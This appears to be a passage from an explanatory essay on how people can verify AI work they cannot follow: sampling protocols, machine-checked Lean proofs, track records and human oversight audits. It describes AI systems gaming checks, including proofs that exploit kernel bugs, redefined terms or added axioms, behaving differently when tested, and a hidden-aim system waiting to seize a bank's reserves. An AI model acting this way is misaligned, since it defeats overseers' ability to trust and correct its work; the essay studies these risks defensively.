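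In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi explain why no efficient single-prover method can handle every task of this kind. If the outcome depends on each of many unpredictable judgements, one false answer can change it, so the verifier has to check them all. They then prove that single-prover methods do work under either of two conditions.

One condition is that the result tolerates a few wrong answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever no more than a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. Their simplest protocol for this case runs as follows:

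1. The AI lists every question that the task puts to the lawyer, with the lawyer's supposed answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, after which it can't feasibly change an entry without being caught.
2. The AI proves, by standard methods, that these answers lead to its conclusion.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the lawyer.
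4. The verifier accepts if the lawyer gives the same answers.

If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, and the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most 13.5%. For ε = 5%, the lawyer answers 40 questions, even if the task involves a million. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance further.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer of several people. This helps against scattered human mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on the same step. Suppose the bank's argument needs all 300,000 of its steps, and the AI reports five people's verdicts on each. Three false verdicts on one step are enough to change the result, but they are only two in a million of the 1.5 million verdicts, so the protocol would need about a million checks.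 To be robust in the required sense, the conclusion has to survive the loss of many steps, as it might if it rested on overlapping evidence. Chen, Kalai and Xi list a theory of how redundancy produces robustness among their open questions.

The other condition is that the judgements have algebraic structure, so that a polynomial of low degree gives all the answers. The verifier then needs to check only one randomly chosen point, because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere. A standard method can extend a database into such a polynomial. Human judgement is less likely to be suitable, because the random point will usually not correspond to any real question that the lawyer could be asked.

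Both results assume that the verifier has an exact description of the task and lacks only the time to carry it out. A bank can't yet use either result if it can't say which judgements would together establish that its software is safe.

### Restoring the AI to an earlier state

The cryptographic fingerprint stops the AI from changing its answers to suit the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues found another way to do this in October 2026. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state once the AI has worked out its full list of answers. She then asks about one entry at a time, restoring the saved state before each new question. The AI answers each question with no record of her other questions, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Its possible replies from the saved state work like a written list that it can no longer edit.

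Like the earlier protocol, this one requires a robust computation. Its guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't rely on cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. But the guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't restore, because even a single notes file would let it keep track of her questions.

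One test of the protocol used images of handwritten digits. A small classifier predicted the digit from only six pixels of an image at a time and was right 59% of the time. The computation ran this classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The number of votes ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the verifier typically had to check only 74 to 80 of them, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result.

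The sampling formula explains why that number hardly changed as the number of votes grew. The margin stayed roughly the same, and about 31% of the votes would have had to be wrong to reverse a typical result. If that many were wrong, 77 random checks would miss every error with probability 0.69⁷⁷, or about one in 2.5 trillion.

Guan and colleagues chose 50 images with clear majorities, so the experiment doesn't show that realistic tasks are this robust. They also point out that for a simple vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many votes without the prover. The protocol is meant for computations that do more with the answers than count them, or that choose later questions based on earlier answers. On the largest cases, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain calculation. No person or language model took part in the test.

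### What the bank could sample

The bank's safety argument fails the robustness condition as it stands, because every step has to be right. The engineer could instead run the new code on copies of old payments and check 300 of the results at random. If she finds no errors, that suggests the code gets fewer than 1% of payments wrong. At a bank that makes a million payments a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 errors a day.

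A random sample is even less likely to reveal a fault that occurs only under rare conditions. Suppose the code pays twice only when a payment is retried after the exchange rate has moved, which happens to one payment in 100,000. A random sample of 300 will include such a payment about 0.3% of the time. If the reviewer samples only payments of this kind, the first one she examines will reveal the fault, but she has to know that the combination of a retry and a rate change matters. Where a computer can compare every payment with the accounts, it should, so that she can focus on questions that need judgement.

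She could also restore the AI to its state just after it finished the code and ask separately how a retried payment keeps its number, what happens when the connection drops, and which records the duplicate filter checks. Coding systems tend to keep notes and logs, and the bank would have to restore those too. Contradictory answers would be a good reason to refuse the change, but consistent answers would be weaker evidence for accepting it, since an AI that has misunderstood the code may give the same wrong account every time.

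Finally, the bank could sample a few whole changes and review each one completely. It could then estimate how often the AI's changes are unsafe, but it would learn little about any particular change it hadn't reviewed. If thirty complete reviews found nothing wrong, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the changes are unsafe. For changes as large as this one, those reviews would take 6,000 hours and still not be enough to confirm the engineer's starting assumption that 95 in 100 are safe.

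## When does a machine-checked process deserve trust?

A proof assistant checks every step of a long argument by computer, whereas a random sample leaves most steps unread. The reader only has to read the claim at the end. Thomas Hales turned to one for this reason when the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture ran out of energy to check it. The bank's engineer could use one too if someone could state in a formal language what she wants to know about the payment code.

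### How a proof assistant works

The author supplies a formal statement of the exact claim and a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of the proof assistant, checks whether the proof establishes the statement.

In Lean, a statement determines what kind of object would count as a proof of it. A proof of "A and B" must be a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. A proof of "if X, then Y" must be a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. Suppose the statement is "if A and B, then B and A":

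1. The author offers a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts.
2. The kernel works out that the input will be a proof of A followed by a proof of B.
3. After the swap, the output is a proof of B followed by a proof of A.
4. "B and A" requires exactly such a pair, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on what A and B are about. In a longer proof, the kernel checks each intermediate result once, and later steps can cite it.

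A longer proof takes the computer more time and memory to check, but it adds little work for the reader. A person would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in 17 million steps, whereas a kernel applies the same rules consistently. If the kernel's rules and code are correct, a 17-million-line proof is as safe as a ten-line one, but an error in either could let the kernel accept even a ten-line proof of a false statement.

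Machine-checking a proof doesn't rely on the author's honesty, so it has the soundness an engineer needs when facing an untrusted AI. Completeness is weaker, because a true claim fails if nobody can find a proof or the computer runs out of memory. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that readers who have confirmed the formal statement can leave the line-by-line work to the kernel and spend their time judging whether the result is significant and the proof insightful.

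### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes about two lines of Lean. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The formal statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definitions of "complex number" and "zeta function" come from Mathlib, a shared library that, by Hales's count, has over 700 contributors and 100,000 definitions.

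Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026 without a readable paper. That afternoon a computer at MIT finished compiling it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independent kernels then checked the whole exported proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier on his blog, Xena, as tests for AI-written Lean code:

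1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they had obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib.
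4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the kernel? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

*ProofVMM* (2026) describes these as the consensus criteria for important machine-checked proofs. People can apply them without understanding the argument, so explaining its new ideas to mathematicians was a separate task. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) made an early attempt at this by dividing the argument into 14 components and linking them to the code. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years.

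Nielsen argued that the proof was empty. On the way to the final theorem, a condition meant to describe some geometry was defined simply as "True", so it held automatically. Nielsen concluded that the code had proved only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. Schiller (2026) tested this in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* by rebuilding the archive, which took 52 hours, and tracing the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the proof depends.

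A trivial step can't make a valid proof invalid, though Nielsen was right that the trivial condition was there. Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two entries, one stating "True" and the other that 5 = 2 + 3. Anyone can use the second entry to prove that 5 = 2 + 3, and the first does no harm. A meaningless step in a written argument is a reason to suspect that the author is confused or bluffing, but in a checked proof the conclusion still follows if the kernel is sound, even if the step is useless.

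### Does the formal statement say the right thing?

Buzzard illustrates his first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. His Lean version looks right at first glance:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

But Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as properly written, but a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof.

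Somebody would discover that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds with no sign of a problem. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose the bank recorded balances as natural numbers and asked for a proof that no payment leaves an account below zero. The AI could prove it immediately, even for code that lets a customer with 60 dollars spend 100.

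Such errors are common even in material that researchers use to test AI systems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks of about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 faults that a computer could confirm. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. The totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap, and they don't show how often carefully vetted statements are wrong.

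The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had every definition it needed. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof, and the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptions that belong to no regular family. In November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

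He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and therefore unprovable. But if a faulty definition were too broad, the list would cover everything it should and more. The theorem would then be weaker than intended, and a proof could still succeed.

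At 200 lines an hour, someone who knows both Lean and group theory could read the 5,600 lines in 28 hours. That is far less work than reading the proof, but somebody still has to do it. Buzzard reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but expresses a different theorem from the paper's. OpenAI's large release of mathematics in October 2026 included Lean code for 290 results. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

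A correct formal statement also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until the code compiles. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the written argument remains unchecked.

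### Does the code prove it, and who has checked?

Answering the second question can require a very powerful computer when the proof is large. Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). When Buzzard tried to compile the code, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

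He then confirmed the proof, but wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from it, because he was already 99.9% sure of the older proof. A check is worth more when there is more doubt. Avigad and colleagues say the Lean code played a key role in convincing people of the Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

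The third question guards against code that compiles but doesn't prove the intended statement. An AI could redefine a familiar term, so that the final line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something easier to prove. It could also add the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The usual defence is a tool called comparator. The reader puts the intended statement in one file and the AI puts its proof in another. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool then guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the code can't escape the isolated environment it runs in.

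The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this tool for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Even an AI with no hostile intention can produce a proof that wrongly passes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault in software surrounding the kernel that made Lean report success without a proper check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model released in 2025, had passed because of it. Training that rewards an AI whenever Lean reports success will reward false successes as much as real ones.

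### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. The Lean kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had left out a necessary check in one part of its code. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a fault like this could let the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Three days later another researcher reduced the problem to a short proof of a falsehood, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

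Users who doubt the kernel can run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. But a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed about a week before. Two checkers with independent errors would rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but an author can search for a proof that exploits a fault in each, and the Collatz proof combined the two bugs in this way.

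Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, another proof assistant, is more pessimistic. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that kernels like Lean's contain too much, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days after he wrote this, de Moura reported that an AI specialising in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The AI was deliberately searching for bugs, so these cases don't quite answer Paulson, but they do show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

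The more ambitious response was to prove a checker correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes supervising Claude as it wrote con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the checker, but it assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions, and it was itself checked by the official Lean kernel. A fault in the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program, could also defeat the guarantee. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

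de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean has included both versions, along with two other additional checkers, since October. When Sutherland ran the bundled versions on the Riemann proof, they declined to give a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition that it used. A newer version of con-leche did, and accepted the proof. A checker that stops when it meets something unfamiliar loses some completeness but stays sound.

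Fewer people may be able to run all these checks as proofs grow. De Moura writes that the present method of exporting proofs to other checkers won't work for the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines. A reader without a suitable machine then has to rely on reports from people who have one. The Riemann proof had dozens of such people, many with no connection to Anthropic, but a proof about one bank's software would probably have two at most.

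### Proofs about software

A computer follows the bank's payment code exactly, so the code is already a formal object, and a proof assistant can check proofs about it directly. Until recently, this was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. According to figures in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

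The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal statements that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, then proved them, which covered the inputs that the tests had never tried. While attempting the proofs, it found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one that made a program write past the end of its memory on certain inputs.

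The statements are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to 239 starting points in the libraries, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They also don't cover whether the output is right, so a compression library that returned the wrong file every time could still satisfy them by never crashing. For one piece of software, the compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved the much stronger claim that the code follows the published standard.

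"Never crashes" is a good target partly because it is short and means nearly the same thing for every program. The bank needs a statement about payments, and might start by requiring that no two transfers carry the same payment number. Code that gives each retry a new number would meet this requirement and still pay the customer's landlord twice, and code that never sends money would also meet it. The bank would have to add that a retry keeps the original order's number and that every valid order eventually produces a transfer. No code can guarantee a transfer if the network never comes back, so the statement would also need an assumption about the network.

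*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats acceptance by a verifier as the weakest of three tests. The second is whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and the third is whether the specification captures what people wanted. A proof of a specification that every program satisfies would pass the second test and fail the third. The bank could check for this weakness by deliberately breaking the code, for example by making it pay twice. If the AI can still prove that the code meets the specification, the specification is too weak.

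A proof about code also depends on assumptions about the tools and specifications behind it. An Ethereum Foundation review of one verification project lists among these the kernel, the tool that extracted the mathematical description, and the project's own translation of the official processor specification. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program written and verified in Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which the program ran, which the proof did not cover.

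*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. This helps the engineer, who can't follow 300,000 steps but may well be able to read three pages describing what counts as a payment, a retry and a duplicate. She also understands those pages better than the proof, because they describe the bank's business.

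### Proofs about plans

Plans and policy advice are much harder to put into a formal statement. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI how to distribute a limited supply of vaccine, and the AI recommends a plan with 2,000 pages of supporting argument. The ministry could ask for a proof that, in a given model of the epidemic, the plan leads to fewer expected deaths than any other plan within the budget. A proof assistant could check that this follows from the model, but not whether people in the country mix, travel and refuse vaccines at the rates the model assumes.

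People can also disagree about what makes a vaccine plan "good". A plan that minimises deaths may send most of the vaccine to the very old, while one that saves the most years of life may favour younger people. Each plan could have a valid proof that it is best by its own measure. Choosing between the measures is a question of values, which somebody has to settle before there is anything to prove.

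"Safe" is difficult to define because nobody can list every harm in advance. The bank could name its main worries: duplicate, missing and altered payments. But a vaccine plan might overwhelm hospitals in one region or make people stop trusting doctors, and the ministry may not have thought of either. An AI that searches for plans satisfying a formal definition of safety has no reason to avoid harms the definition leaves out. If the definition counted only deaths in hospital, a plan that kept dying patients at home would score well.

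The ministry could close such gaps by adding conditions, but every condition makes the statement longer. A thorough definition of a good outcome might fill thousands of pages. The ministers would then have the same problem as the engineer, because they could no longer follow the statement, let alone the proof. If the AI also wrote the definition, they would have no independent reason to think it matched what they wanted.

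A limited proof could still help. If a computer has confirmed that the plan follows from 40 stated assumptions, the ministry's experts can spend their time checking those assumptions instead of 2,000 pages of reasoning. They may find that six of the assumptions are guesses. They could then ask which guesses the recommendation depends on, and the AI could prove that the plan remains the best one as long as, say, between half and nine tenths of people accept the vaccine. That would be a claim about a model, but people could compare that range with surveys.

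### Trust from a track record

Where nobody can write a suitable formal statement, the bank can still count how often the AI's work has failed. Computational reliabilism treats such a track record as one of the grounds for trust. The record supports an estimate of how often failures happen in cases like those already seen, whereas a proof covers every case in its statement, including cases that have never occurred.

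Suppose the AI has made 3,000 changes without a failure. As with random checks, if each change had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a record this clean would occur only about one time in 20, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would need three million changes without a failure.

At ten changes a week, even 3,000 trials would take almost six years. Few companies keep the same AI system for that long, and a record applies only to the version that produced it. The changes also have to be independent. If the 3,000 consisted of 150 different kinds of change, each repeated 20 times with trivial variations, they might count as only about 150 trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%. Undetected failures raise the limit too. Even with 3,000 independent trials, it would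 rise from 0.1% to 0.3% if the bank discovered only one failure in three.

The inference also assumes that future work resembles past work. A test on 3,000 random payments would probably miss the rare fault that appears when a payment is retried after the exchange rate has moved. But in a currency crisis, such payments might make up one in 200. The failure rate would then be 0.5%, five times the supposed limit, even though nobody had changed the code. The original calculation was correct for the payments the bank was handling at the time.

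Breitner writes that checking Lean proofs with several programs had worked well for many years, with very few serious bugs. But most of those proofs came from people who wanted to prove theorems, not fool the Lean kernel. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding bugs, and several turned up within weeks. The earlier record showed how well the kernel worked for honest authors, but was much weaker evidence about authors who might search for its faults.

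The inference fails more completely if the AI behaves differently when people are testing it. If it always recognises tests, it will pass all 3,000 whether or not it would cause harm in real use, so a clean record gives the bank no reason to change its estimate. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about 30 of the 3,000 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't expect anyone to check, and the limit rises from 0.1% to almost 10%. The bank wouldn't know which figure to use without knowing how good the AI is at recognising tests.

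Testing the AI on real work, with checks at times it can't predict, removes some of the clues that it is being tested. But this doesn't help with an AI that waits for a rare opportunity. A system with a hidden aim might handle 3,000 routine changes perfectly and misuse the first one that gives it control over the bank's reserves. The engineer can't predict from the record what the AI would do then, because the record contains no such case.

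## What can a human overseer still do without following the reasons?

An engineer can refuse to give an AI control of a bank's reserves even if she can't follow any of its argument or predict what it would do with that control. People call this power to refuse "oversight," but they also use the word for understanding the AI's reasons, being able to test them, and being answerable for the result. A person can have any one of these without the others.

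Suppose four other people at the bank deal with the 40,000-line payment change. A contractor has studied the code for months and can explain how every part works, but she has no access to the test system and no say in what the bank installs. A tester runs the code on a million old payments and compares the results with the bank's records, without reading the code. The night operator can switch back to the old software with one command, but she knows only that an alarm has gone off. The head of payments signed the release form and will have to explain any failure to the regulator. He has not read the code, can't test it, and will probably hear of a fault only after it has caused damage.

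Bodkin and colleagues discuss the danger of putting someone in his position. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without being able to understand or control it.

### Is approval without comprehension empty?

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". Their main concern is AI that helps to build more advanced AI. They start from a 2024 consensus statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that people must expressly approve, and take part in, any step by which an AI system copies or improves itself. Someone who would approve anything the AI produced satisfies its wording without restraining the AI.

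Bodkin and colleagues also give practical reasons for looking closely at an AI's work. Researchers who don't are less likely to notice that it faked a test or left a job half finished. A fault in research code can end up in a trained model, where it may go unnoticed and fixing it means retraining the model. Bodkin and colleagues don't accept review by a second AI as a substitute, because nobody has proved it adequate.

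Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, either at random or because something suggests that nobody read it carefully. They study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at too short notice for them to catch up on what they don't know.
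3. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find their way around the code, but not to answer questions.
4. For every important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since experts can't yet do that.
5. If the team fails, the developer pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

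In one invented example, a team has used AI to write most of a program that trains models with many different settings and passes the best one on to other teams. An auditor asks the team leader what happens to a training run that stops early. The leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could rank first. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change on time.

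In another invented example, an engineer passes the audit despite a flaw in the analysis under review, because the engineer could explain the analysis and recognised the weakness when the auditor pressed. The audits test what people understand, so a team that understood its payment code well could pass and still have missed a way for a payment to go through twice.

Random selection suits this purpose because the auditors are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

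Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They admit that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits couldn't detect ignorance. The audits also have a problem in principle, because if an AI wrote code that no human could understand, every team would fail and the developer would have to stop using that code, however reliable it was.

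### Are people reading less?

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in public AI projects. They collected changes from 224 organisations and compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each adopted change, they recorded whether a person other than the author had reviewed it and how many comments reviewers left on particular lines. They counted a change as AI-written if it carried a marker that AI coding tools often leave. They separately analysed 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes adopted in a single quarter.

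| Type of change | Share reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Share reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Marker of AI | No such changes | 71% | No such changes | 1.44 |
| From the 42 high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.35–2.23 | 0.80 |

People were still reviewing almost four in five changes without a marker, but they made fewer than half as many comments per line as in early 2024. For changes with a marker, the number of comments per line was 36% of the early-2024 figure.

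Much of this fall comes from changes getting longer. Based on the study's totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without a marker and 770 with one. Reviewers made about 1.4 comments per change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the change had a marker. They seem to have given each change slightly less attention, even though the changes were much longer.

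Comments are an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer may read good code carefully and leave no comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files that hardly anyone would comment on. Many developers also use AI without leaving a marker, so the comparison group contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. The figures suggest that reviewers look less closely at each line, but they don't measure how much reviewers understood. Private code at the leading AI companies may differ from these public projects.

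### How much does an overseer need to understand?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person who oversees an AI must be able to do three things:

- Check whether an output is right, and not only whether it sounds plausible.
- Rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when the AI fails or misleads.
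- Recognise when the evidence is missing or the risk too high, and stop or pass the case to someone else.

They hold that strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. The bank's night operator can stop the software, but she would fall below the minimum because she can't tell a fault in the code from a fault in the network.

The proposal doesn't limit how much work people give to AI or require them to be able to do that work by hand. A programmer doesn't have to remember the grammar of a programming language, and a doctor doesn't have to diagnose patients without AI. Lin and colleagues also say they don't require "full reasoning reconstruction", which seems to conflict with their demand that people be able to rebuild the reasoning chain. The two statements are compatible if an overseer has to reconstruct how the task works, but not the AI's whole argument. The bank's engineer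 would then have to explain, without help, that the software is safe only if a retried payment keeps its number, and work out what would happen if it didn't, but she wouldn't have to reproduce 300,000 steps.

People may lose this kind of understanding if they stop using it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Lin and colleagues add that a very reliable AI can make the problem harder to notice, since people rarely have to deal with a failure. They recommend regular tests without AI, such as hiding a fault in the software and asking an engineer to diagnose it.

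They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. That is plausible in emergencies, when partly understanding the software may not help. But they report no experiment that locates the threshold, and in routine work oversight could decline gradually.

Sometimes no overseer can meet the minimum. Lin and colleagues say the organisation should then redesign the work, change the overseer's role, or move the responsibility to people who can carry it. If the bank gave its engineer two days to approve 40,000 lines, the managers who set that deadline should be held responsible for the result.

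### When the goal is wrong

Many would say these proposals ask too much. Suppose the engineer signs only if the code passes its tests, a proof assistant accepts the proof, and a capable critic finds no fault. If unsafe changes usually fail at least one of these checks, her signature is good evidence that the change is safe, even though she hasn't followed the argument. Durán and Formanek's account of trust in computer simulations supports accepting a result on this basis. Lin and colleagues argue that an AI with an excellent average record can still fail in rare cases, and that somebody must then be able to step in. This gives the bank good reason to keep people who can repair its software, but it doesn't show that the engineer was wrong to approve the change.

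Both positions have a problem if the bank's formal requirement is wrong. Suppose it says that every valid order must produce exactly one payment, but the bank forgot to add that customers can cancel an order until the money leaves. The AI's code meets the requirement as written, but it still sends cancelled payments, each exactly once, for the right amount and to the right account.

The proof is valid, so the critic finds no flaw in it, and any test based on the requirement will pass. Even an engineer who followed all 300,000 steps might approve the change, since each step correctly supports what the bank asked for. Understanding the reasons would help her only if she happened to wonder, while reading, what the code does with cancellations.

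She is more likely to notice the omission if she reads the requirement and thinks about what customers do, which takes knowledge of payments but not of the proof. The tester might also find it without understanding the code, by replaying last month's orders and comparing the result with the payments the old system made. Every cancelled order would show up as an extra payment. His check works because he compares the code with something other than the requirement.

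Reliable checks can therefore justify accepting a conclusion whose reasons nobody has followed, but only if the checks tested that conclusion. Bodkin and colleagues include misstated requirements among the faults that careless reviewers miss, and an auditor who asked what the code was supposed to do might well uncover this one. That is a stronger argument for requiring people to understand the goal than for requiring them to follow every reason.

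### When to act on reasons nobody has read

The engineer still has to decide whether to install the change. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *gain* the benefit to the bank if it is, and *loss* the cost if it is not, both compared with refusing. On average, installing it brings

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss

This is positive when

*p* > loss / (gain + loss)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, *p* must exceed 99%. At her starting estimate of 95%, installing the change would lose the bank 4 on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4). She needs a check that safe changes pass more than about 5.2 times as often as unsafe ones. For example, if the change passed a check that 80% of safe changes and 10% of unsafe ones pass, her estimate would rise to 99.3%.

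If the bank can reverse the change and so cut the loss to 4, *p* only has to exceed 80%. Her 95% is then enough, and installing the change brings an average benefit of 0.75 even if she reads none of the argument. Making a mistake easy to undo can therefore help her as much as a good deal of evidence.

The probability *p* has to account for doubt about the goal as well as the code. Suppose a proof makes her practically certain that the code meets the requirement, but she is only 98% sure that the requirement is what the bank needs. Then *p* is about 98%, which is enough only if the bank can reverse the change.

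Reversal also depends on someone noticing the fault in time. Suppose the loss is 4 if the bank catches a fault early and 99 if it doesn't. If it catches 90% of faults early, the average loss is 13.5, and *p* must exceed 93%. If it catches only 80%, the average loss is 23, and *p* must exceed 96%. With *p* estimated at 95%, the engineer should install the change only if the bank would catch more than about 84% of faults early.

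The bank could limit the loss from a bad change by trying the new code on 1% of customers, holding each payment for an hour, and keeping the old version ready to run. It can't always recover money that has reached another bank, so holding payments may help more than being able to switch the software back. The engineer should also check whether the change affects the alarms or the ability to switch back. If it does, she can't count on reversal to limit the loss and should use the 99% threshold.

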